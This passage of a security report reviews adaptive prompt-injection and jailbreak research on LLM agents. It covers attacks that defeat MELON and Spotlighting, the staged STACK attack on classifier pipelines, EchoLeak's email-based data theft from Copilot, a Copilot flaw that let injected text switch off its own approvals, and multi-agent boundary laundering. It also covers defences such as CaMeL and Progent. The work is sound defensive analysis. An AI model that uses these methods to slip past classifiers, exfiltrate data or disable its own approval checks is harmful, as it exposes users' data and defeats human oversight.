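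An attack can be designed around the way a defence detects injections. MELON, for example, runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to an instruction in the tool results. Without any information about the defence, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B. When given the MELON paper and code, it found injections that take effect in the normal run but not in the summarising run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

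The study's best-known result is for Spotlighting, a defence that puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Attack success rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with the search attack. Both figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injections in the tool results of simulated agents. The full results vary a lot by model.

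| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% figure is for MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had trained to resist injection, so most of the apparent protection came from the model rather than from Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting seems to have helped against the adaptive attack, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would overcome it. A model with a perfect score on a fixed test can still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. The fixed attack never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive one succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios within 800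 queries.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, so these results do not measure a full stack. They write that their attacks also worked against several guardrails together, but they give no figures for that. Their nearest figures are for a pair of layers, MetaSecAlign with the PIGuard filter in front of it. Adding the filter lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 96% to 64%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 73% to 38%. None of the 12 defences was a sandbox, a set of tool permissions or a human approver. The group also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

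More than 500 people took part in the human red-teaming, which offered $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

However, most human attempts failed. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. So a defence that somebody eventually defeats can still make each attempt much less likely to work. These rates are noisy because participants differed greatly in skill and chose how hard to try. In another challenge, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), though a filter probably doesn't make attacks easier.

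### A staged attack on a pipeline

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes an attack on several layers together. The researchers tested it on a pipeline made up of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, a classifier that checked the user's request and another that checked the model's answer. They made both classifiers by prompting a smaller model, Gemma 2, with instructions and a few examples. The test favoured the defence because they set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most uses.

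The attacks tried to obtain answers to ClearHarm, a set of requests for unambiguously dangerous information. Three ordinary attacks all scored 0% against the pipeline. The most effective overall, which rephrases each request with persuasion techniques, had succeeded on 99% of the requests when the model had no classifiers around it.

McKenzie and colleagues then dealt with the layers one at a time. They used the rephrasing attack to get the model to answer, then ran an automated search for text that would make the input classifier accept the request. The output classifier was harder to reach because it reads only what the model writes. They searched for a second piece of text that would mislead it, and used the request to tell the model to repeat that text in its answer. They built four complete attacks this way, and the best succeeded on 71% of the requests, with up to 40 rephrasings of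 each. The computing cost about $1,000, not counting the experiments to find good settings.

The staged attack relied on knowing which component had blocked each query. Suppose that each of three layers has a weakness, and that one in every 100 tricks the attacker could try will exploit it. If the system reveals only that the whole request failed, the attacker has to find three working tricks at once, and there are

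100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

combinations to search. If the system reveals which layer objected, the attacker can solve the layers in order, in at most

100 + 100 + 100 = 300

attempts. The feedback turns a product into a sum, and with it goes most of the benefit of making an attacker defeat several layers at once. The example assumes that the tricks don't interfere with one another. In the experiment they did interfere somewhat, since the text that misled the classifiers also made the model less likely to give a useful answer.

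The classifiers' confidence scores were hidden in this experiment, so McKenzie and colleagues tried each candidate text on 16 different requests and counted how many got through. Hiding the scores increased the number of queries the attack needed but didn't stop it.

They also tried an attack for cases where refusals don't reveal which component refused the request. They built an imitation pipeline with different classifiers, found texts that worked there and used them on the real one. This transfer attack worked on 33% of the requests and cost about $30 in computing. The test somewhat favoured the attacker because, to save time, the researchers chose which texts to use by testing them on the target's separate components, which a real attacker in this position could not do. They argue that an attacker could test the texts on the whole pipeline instead, but they didn't measure how well that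 would work.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend several ways to make such attacks harder:

- Make refusals look the same whichever component caused them, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request.
- Run every component even after one has blocked the request, so that the response time reveals nothing.
- Keep the classifiers and close relatives of them private, which means not releasing their weights or offering them as a separate moderation service.
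- Train the classifiers on private data, or build them from a private model, so that an attacker's imitation resembles them less.

They add that an output classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it would have stopped their transfer attack, because it would have reached the harmful part before the misleading text at the end. They did not test any of these measures separately.

A looser version of the approach also worked on two commercial systems, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The researchers found a different weakness in each component and combined them. Anthropic and OpenAI then fixed some of these weaknesses. On Claude Opus 4, the automated search failed at first because the input classifier blocked every candidate, which left nothing to learn from. The researchers had to find a partly successful trick by hand before the search could improve it.

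### What carries over from chatbots to agents

*STACK* concerns jailbreaks, in which the attacker wants a harmful answer, while an attacker using indirect injection usually wants a harmful action. McKenzie and colleagues say their results are relevant to pipelines that protect agents from prompt injection, but they did not test an agent, so the 71% figure isn't a reliable estimate for one.

The method of working through the layers in order also applies to any agent whose classifiers check incoming and outgoing text. How well it works depends partly on how much feedback the attacker gets. A jailbreaker sees every refusal, but someone who plants an instruction in a bug report may have to infer the result from a public comment or the lack of one.

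An attack on an agent can also be easier than the jailbreaks McKenzie and colleagues tested, because it may need to cause only one wrong tool call. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judging model gave the answer the highest scores for being specific and convincing.

The release assistant also has layers unlike any in *STACK*, including rules written in ordinary code. The trick with the output classifier works because that classifier is a language model. To get past a rule in ordinary code, the attacker needs a mistake in the rule or a harmful action that the rule allows.

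### EchoLeak, an attack fitted to one product

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, relied on mistakes in ordinary rules. Copilot is an office assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chat messages. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that security researchers at Aim Labs found an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. They only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, which covered many common office topics to make this likely.

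Four of Copilot's protections stood in the way.

| Protection | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | Keep hostile instructions away from the model | The email seemed to address its human reader and never mentioned an AI |
| Removal of external links from answers | Prevent an answer from carrying data out in a web address | The filter did not recognise some less common ways of writing links and images |
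| List of sites from which the browser may load images | Prevent the page from contacting an attacker's server | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
| References to the sources of an answer | Show the employee where the information came from | The email told its reader not to refer to it |

The four protections, which included a trained classifier, a text filter and a browser rule, did not share a weakness. Such variety should prevent a common-cause failure, but the researchers got through by finding a different gap in each one.

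The gap in the browser rule best fits the definition of an architecture-specific attack. Including a Microsoft service on the list of allowed addresses was reasonable, and it can be useful for such a service to fetch outside addresses, but the combination gave the attacker a way to send data out. The browser rule might well have passed a test on its own, because the browser contacted only addresses on the list.

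Ravia's account also describes people going through the adaptive loop. The first version of the attack needed the employee to click a link. The researchers switched to an image, which a browser loads without a click, but the list of permitted sites blocked it. They found a service on the list that would forward the data, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation. They kept looking until they found another service without that condition.

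According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the fix in May, before publication in June. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls it the first known case of a prompt injection used to steal data from a production system. But the theft was a demonstration by researchers, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Aim sells protection against this type of attack, so it has a reason to stress how serious and new the problem was.

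Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks all depend on a system that can access private data, reads hostile text and can send data out. This suggests that removing one of the three conditions would be a simpler defence than fixing each filter, although an office assistant would be much less useful if it couldn't read private files or couldn't read outside email.

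Many published attacks have several steps. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, divide attacks on LLM applications into seven stages, from getting an instruction into the model's context to carrying out the final harm. They examined 36 prominent studies and incidents and found at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages. They chose well-known cases, so the count doesn't show how often ordinary attackers use that many stages. Each additional stage gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

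### How defenders can slow the loop down

The researchers in these studies had advantages that many attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves plenty of computing power, and they say they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. A team that runs an agent also cares about the difficulty, and it can make attacks harder by limiting the number of attempts, suspending accounts, hiding feedback and fixing weaknesses quickly.

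A limit on attempts helps more against attacks that need more attempts. When the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. Suspending an account after five suspicious bug reports could therefore interrupt most of these searches.

The staged attack in *STACK* needs far more queries than the transfer attack. Its search against the input classifier ran for 1,024 rounds, with 16 candidate texts per round and 16 requests to test them on. If every candidate was tested on every request, that makes about 262,000 queries, and the researchers repeated the search 20 times. McKenzie and colleagues write that Anthropic would have banned their account for the volume of harmful queries if it hadn't approved the research. The transfer attack runs its search on the attacker's own computers, so the target receives only 40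 queries for each harmful request.

Bans can also come too late. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5 flagged the researchers' harmful conversations, but only after the model had given a complete answer. Because of gaps in OpenAI's identity checks, the researchers could then start new conversations that OpenAI did not connect to the old ones.

Indirect injection makes bans more complicated, because the account that runs the agent belongs to the victim. Instead of suspending that account, the release team has to limit the people who file bug reports. If an attacker practises on a private copy of the assistant, only the model's vendor may be able to notice.

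Two of the experiments suggest that attacks are less successful when attackers have less information about the defence, but still often succeed. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. In *STACK*, the success rate was 33% for the transfer attack and 71% for the attack that relied on knowing which component had blocked it. These are single comparisons, and the attacks in *STACK* also differed in other ways.

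Hiding feedback from attackers also hides it from honest users. If the release assistant's classifier blocks a genuine bug report, the person who filed it will want to know why. The team could send the same neutral message for every refusal, offer a way to reach a maintainer, and record the responsible layer in a private log. It should still share these details with its own testers. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human red-teamers about every defence in the system, since a test that relies on testers not knowing the defences will overstate the protection if the details leak.

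Rapid patching works well against long chains, because fixing any essential step breaks the whole attack until the attacker finds a replacement. The EchoLeak researchers had already found several replacements, including more than one link format and more than one forwarding service, so a fix that blocks a single address or format may not last long. Microsoft took about four months to finalise its fix, which would have left users exposed for a long time if criminals had known about the flaw.

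A model's response to misleading text is harder to patch. MetaSecAlign's developers trained it on examples of attacks and reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues argue from earlier work on image classifiers that training gives lasting protection only if it generates new attacks against the model as it learns. At least one 2026 project, GPT-Red, does this by training an attacking model and a defending model against each other.

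Higher costs deter some attackers more than others. A $1,000 bill may put off someone looking for any vulnerable agent, but it is a small sum to an attacker who wants to place malicious code in a library that thousands of developers install.

### How robust are models to adaptive attacks in 2026?

The largest recent test with human attackers is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered tool use, coding and control of a computer's screen. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

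Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts at the lower rate and 8 at the higher. Some of the attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker might not have to start afresh for each target.

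Attackers in the competition had more information than they usually would, because they saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That is fair given the attackers' information, but not given their skill, because the success rates average over beginners and experts. The rates also count every exploratory attempt. Participants asked for a verdict on only about a quarter of their attempts, and roughly 13% of those succeeded.

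Developers have since made their models more resistant to the attacks from this competition. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that those attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But the attacks were made for older models, so the low rate may be a poor guide to how well the newer models resist new attacks. To test this, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker.

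Their attacker consists of several teams of LLM agents that search for injections together. Each team starts with a suggested strategy. The agents test candidate injections, look at the best results from other teams and leave notes on shared boards. The system saves successful strategies for later searches. The researchers used it on four versions of Gemini and several open-weight models, in 100 invented scenarios. The aim was to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the attacker has to get a model that is booking a tutoring session to record somebody's vital signs.

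The swarm reliably found injections that worked, even against models that had seemed robust. Every target model was much less resistant to more capable attacking agents. A robustness figure can therefore go out of date as attackers get better models, even if the agent never changes. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had remarkably low resistance, although they do well on ordinary tests of ability.

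The experiment does not show how often such attacks would do real harm. The researchers turned off the protections that Google places around Gemini, so the results measure Gemini's trained resistance, not Google's full set of defences. The target actions were also harmless, and a model might follow a harmless instruction but refuse a dangerous one. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to separate a model's ability to ignore injected instructions from its knowledge of security. They also point out that harmless steps can add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

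Attackers also can't yet download a tool like this. Most researchers keep their adaptive attack software private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open-source tool they could use to reproduce such attacks, and it had a very low success rate even against older models.

Weaker attackers can still break many published defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested an inexpensive adaptive attack that uses a few LLM queries to improve its injections. On an agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. Against four of them, the adaptive attack regained much of the success that the defences had removed.

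The exception was Progent, which uses software outside the model to check tool calls against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* found something similar with a hand-written adaptive attack on a different model. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. Rewording an attack seems to help little when the defence doesn't check wording. However, that test used only one attack template, and a more determined attacker would look for harmful tool calls that the policy permits.

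## What gaps remain when security comes from the agent's design?

Progent belongs to a group of defences built on the assumption that the model will sometimes be deceived. They limit what it can do when that happens. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the aim for such designs, which is that untrusted text must have no way to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

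Several older ideas from computer security serve this aim. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its current task needs. Separation keeps the model that chooses actions away from untrusted text. Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the labels before the data goes anywhere.

These designs appeal to engineers because a model trained to resist prompt injection is more likely to fail as an attacker makes more attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A rule written in ordinary code returns the same result for the same tool call, however many times an attacker tries it.

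### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025, combining separation with information-flow control. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, describes the original system as a planning model, a quarantined model with no tools, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, Priya. The notes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to send them to an outside address as well.

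1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, asks for a summary and sends the summary to Priya.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable, with a tag that records where they came from and who may read them. The planning model never sees them.
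3. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model, which may believe the hidden instruction. With no tools, it can only write a misleading summary.
4. The interpreter stores the summary and gives it the tags of the notes, because the summary depends on them.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small Python function that someone wrote in advance. If the tags show that Priya may not read the notes, the policy blocks the message.

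The outside address receives nothing, because the program contains one message and its recipient came from the employee.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give an exact definition of the main guarantee, which they call control-flow integrity. The agent's choice and order of tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information. In symbols,

calls made = π(d)

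where π is the program and d is the data that the tools return. An attacker may control d but has no influence on π. If the program contains a branch, hostile data can decide which way it goes, but it can't add a branch. The attacker can therefore cause only those sequences of calls that π would produce for some value of d.

The guarantee does not cover what the calls contain. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the summary to "whoever requested it in the meeting", the recipient's address would come from the notes. An attacker could put a false address there without changing the plan, and only the policy could then stop the message.

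These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.
- The tags are correct, and the policies forbid what they should.
- The interpreter works properly, and the attacker cannot alter it.
- Every action that matters goes through the interpreter.

The definition also separates two problems that need different repairs. If hostile notes cause a call that the program could never have made, the guarantee has failed, and the team should look for a bug or a false assumption. If the notes cause harm through calls that the program allows, the attack is outside the guarantee's scope, and the team needs a tighter policy or another control because fixing the interpreter would not help.

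### The cost in completed tasks

On the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, according to figures collected in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. With CaMeL, the agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

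A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but the benchmark may understate it. Wang and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely, whereas real agents often have to decide what to do from what they read, for example by following a configuration file. A defence that hides such content from the planner loses little on a benchmark that rarely requires it. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on AgentPI, a benchmark they built with five kinds of task that do require the agent to act on what it reads. None combined strong security and explainability with high usefulness and speed. Some defences that control the agent's actions cost up to three times as much as the undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

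The release assistant has many tasks of this kind. For example, a maintainer who asks it to fix the bug in a new report doesn't specify which files to change. A planning model that cannot read the report can write only a general program, in which the quarantined model proposes a patch and the interpreter applies it. The program limits which tools the assistant uses, but the person who wrote the report can influence almost everything in the patch.

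### Simpler patterns and Progent's rules

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current class of models. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes and describe six patterns for doing so.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile user can pick any action on the list |
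| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through placeholders | Put false content behind a placeholder |
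| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

CaMeL follows the fifth pattern and adds tags and policies. The patterns are easier to apply when the task is narrow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten example applications and list only the dual-LLM pattern as suitable for a software engineering agent.

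*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the agent read untrusted text and restricts its tool calls with a policy made of rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages to one named person. Ordinary code checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows. An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

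In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the policy needs to allow three more tools. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. CaMeL would struggle with the user's request because its planning model could not read the to-do list.

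Progent deals with the stranger's request by comparing the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy forbade. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement: the agent's permissions can shrink freely but cannot grow without approval.

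| | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text reaches | Only the quarantined model | The agent and the model that updates the policy |
| Main guarantee | No tool calls outside the plan | No new permissions without approval |
| Tracks where data came from | Yes | No |
| Use with an existing agent | Requires a rebuild | Sits between the agent and its tools |

With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB (Agent Security Bench), Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Performance on ordinary tasks fell little on either benchmark. Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee therefore contributed little, and the low rates mostly show that GPT-4o wrote good policies. When the researchers kept the first policy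 throughout, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%.

### What adaptive tests have found

Progent's developers also tried three adaptive attacks on the model that updates the policy, again with automatic approval. Two inserted text asking for wider permissions, and the third used an automated attack tool. All three raised the attack success rate only slightly.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* independently tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Without Progent, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. With Progent, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly less often than the standard one, probably because the adaptive attack was weak, so the result is only mild evidence of robustness. The paper leaves stronger, automatically optimised attacks for later work. It also reported in June 2026 that nobody had run one standard, independent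 set of adaptive attacks across defences of this type, so their reputation still depends mainly on fixed tests.

### Harm through permitted actions

Some attacks need only actions that the policy allows. Shi and colleagues say Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the minimum permissions for the task, such as a seller persuading a shopping agent to prefer one product among several valid choices. They also removed two AgentDojo tasks in which hostile text steers a travel agent towards a different legitimate hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel information could change it directly, and even a person could not tell. Removing these tasks is reasonable for a test of tool permissions, but the 1.0% figure therefore does not measure attacks of this kind.

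False data can also corrupt an authorised decision. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent must find invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. Under the map-reduce pattern, a malicious file can make the LLM instance reading it answer "yes, this is an invoice", but cannot make the agent open or send other files. The attacker could have achieved the same result by submitting a fake invoice. The design removes the extra danger that the LLM added, but the accounts department still needs its usual checks for fake invoices.

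Information can leak even when no tool call contains it. Suppose the planning model writes a program that visits a supplier's public website only if the meeting notes mention cancelling the supplier's contract. Whoever runs the website can learn about the cancellation from the visit. This is a side channel, an unintended route for information. CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels in their system. The interpreter could also treat the decision to visit the website as private, but it would then block many harmless actions that depend on private data.

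### Wrong labels, broad rules and unchecked routes

A correct policy check gives wrong answers if its inputs are wrong. Designs of this kind usually treat the user's request as trusted, so a user who pastes text from a hostile web page into the request gives that text the user's authority. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* also notes that FIDES, another system that labels data, treats data as trusted if its label was forgotten. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

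People and models also write policies that allow too much. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. The solver can prove that a new policy is no broader than the old one, but it can't check whether the old one was already too broad. In the ASB tests, most of the attacks that succeeded used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think that even a person would struggle to tell the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

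Other actions never reach the check. Progent can run as a proxy, a program that the agent's tool traffic passes through. Users can add the proxy without changing the agent, but it cannot control tools built into the agent. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in Cursor, a coding assistant. Cursor's list of permitted terminal commands did not apply to commands built into the shell, so those commands ran even when the list was empty.

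Code creates a further gap because it is data while the agent writes it but becomes instructions when somebody runs it. Liu and colleagues found that removing a coding assistant's direct access to the terminal did not fully stop their attacks, because the assistant could still write malicious commands into source files that developers would later run during their normal work. The release assistant's sandbox has to confine such code, just as it has to confine a malicious test package.

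### A coding assistant that could turn off its own approvals

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* draws on an old standard for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks every action against a policy. The system must always invoke the monitor, which must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. In 2025, security researchers found that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, did not meet the tamper-proofing requirement.

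*GitHub Copilot*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains a flaw called CVE-2025-53773. In the Visual Studio Code editor, Copilot asked the user before running a terminal command, but it could create and change files in the project folder without asking, and it saved those changes immediately. One file in that folder could contain an experimental setting that turned off all confirmations. An attacker could plant text in a source file or web page instructing Copilot to change the setting and then run commands on the developer's computer.

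It was reasonable to let the agent edit project files and to require approval for commands. The weakness came from keeping the approval setting where the agent could edit it. The attack let commands run without approval, so the control failed. But Copilot would still have passed a test that only checked whether it asked before running commands.

Microsoft's advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), confirms a command-injection flaw with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. An attack required the user to trigger the malicious content, and Microsoft listed no known exploitation. The advisory lists only Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12 as affected, although Rehberger demonstrated the attack in Visual Studio Code, a separate product. It does not mention the approval setting, so an engineer who relied on it alone would know to update Visual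 Studio but would not learn the design lesson.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft released its fix on 12 August. According to Maloyan and Namiot, the fix made users take an explicit step to turn on automatic approval. The fix seems to have been incomplete. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-64660 (GCVE-0-2025-64660)* (2025) records another flaw, published in November, that let an attacker bypass a security feature in Visual Studio Code before version 1.106.2. Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* page reproduces a post by Ari Marzuk, one of the researchers Microsoft credited for the first flaw, which describes the new flaw as a bypass of the August fix.

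Protecting one setting is not enough. Embrace The Red names other files Copilot can access that could lead to code execution, including task definitions, lists of tool servers and the settings of other agents in the same folder. Liu and colleagues describe similar abuse of configuration files in Zed, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

The release team can check for this problem by listing everything that could weaken each control, then trying to change each item with the assistant's own permissions. If the repository that the assistant is allowed to edit also contains the firewall's address list, the output checks or the release instructions, the assistant may be able to rewrite its own restrictions. These files should be stored where only maintainers can edit them. If some have to stay in the repository, the service that publishes releases can read them from a version that a maintainer has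 approved.

### Approval by habit

When the agent can't change the approval setting, people are sure to see its requests, but they still have to read them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. This problem, often called approval fatigue, gets worse as routine requests increase, because nearly every request is harmless and people start approving by reflex.

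Progent reduces the number of approval requests. On AgentDojo, only 6% of its policy updates were expansions that needed approval. Each request also deserves more attention, because approving it would give the agent a power it did not have before.

When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the attack success rate fell to 0%. But Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject a malicious address. Their automatic approvals represent a user who accepts everything. Neither setting measures how ordinary people behave when they are busy.

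Vendors still rely on people to check what agents do. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin as saying that better models may eventually need fewer confirmations, but that for now "we need to carefully monitor the actions performed by the model". A team can make this monitoring easier by showing the exact permission or change in each request, in a form the agent did not write. A maintainer who approves a release should see the repository's own comparison of the old and new code. Requests that nobody answers should expire without approval.

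### When one agent's data becomes another agent's instructions

A system with several agents adds boundaries that a design for one agent does not cover. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes control-flow hijacking, in which hostile content manipulates the information agents use to direct each other's work, changing which agent acts next and what it does. This attack could succeed where earlier forms of prompt injection had failed against the same models and frameworks.

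Signing the messages does not solve this. A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not where the sender got the content. If an honest agent copies a hostile sentence from a web page into a message and signs it, the signature is still valid.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how an attack can cross such a boundary even when CaMeL protects every agent. Their system had an orchestrator, an agent that read a database, and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages, all using GPT-5.2. The user asked the orchestrator to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack, and the researchers put an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

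The database agent and the orchestrator followed the same plans they would have followed without the attack. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated that whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the hidden instruction as trusted text and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it moves from one agent to the next.

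In this experiment, the agents had no policies about what data they could send. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped the email, but a policy based on tags might not have, because the tags disappeared when the data became part of a sentence.

Protecting agents separately still stops some attacks. In another test, hostile public data was meant to make a database agent read private records, and CaMeL blocked the attack in all five trials. But Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that if the agents are flexible enough, any system of this type with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data fails to meet their definition of control-flow integrity for the whole system.

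Their proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, gives messages between agents two channels, one for instructions from trusted sources and one for data with its tags. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions and refers to the data through placeholders, as it does with results from its own tools. The researchers tested it on MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
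|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks. It is a poor estimate of the risk from attacks built for one architecture, because an attacker who knew about the gap would aim for it. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the strongest of the five models tested.

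A simpler option is to put one policy around the whole group of agents. Shi and colleagues did this with Progent on a system of one coordinator and six specialists, and the policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. A single policy does not depend on how the agents interpret each other's messages. But it has to allow everything any agent needs for the task, so it may allow each agent more than a separate policy would.

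### A false bug report against the release assistant

Suppose the release team has rebuilt its assistant along the lines of CaMeL and moved all security settings out of the assistant's reach. The team's library unpacks compressed files and refuses any that would expand beyond a certain size, because a very large file could crash the program using the library. An attacker wants that limit removed.

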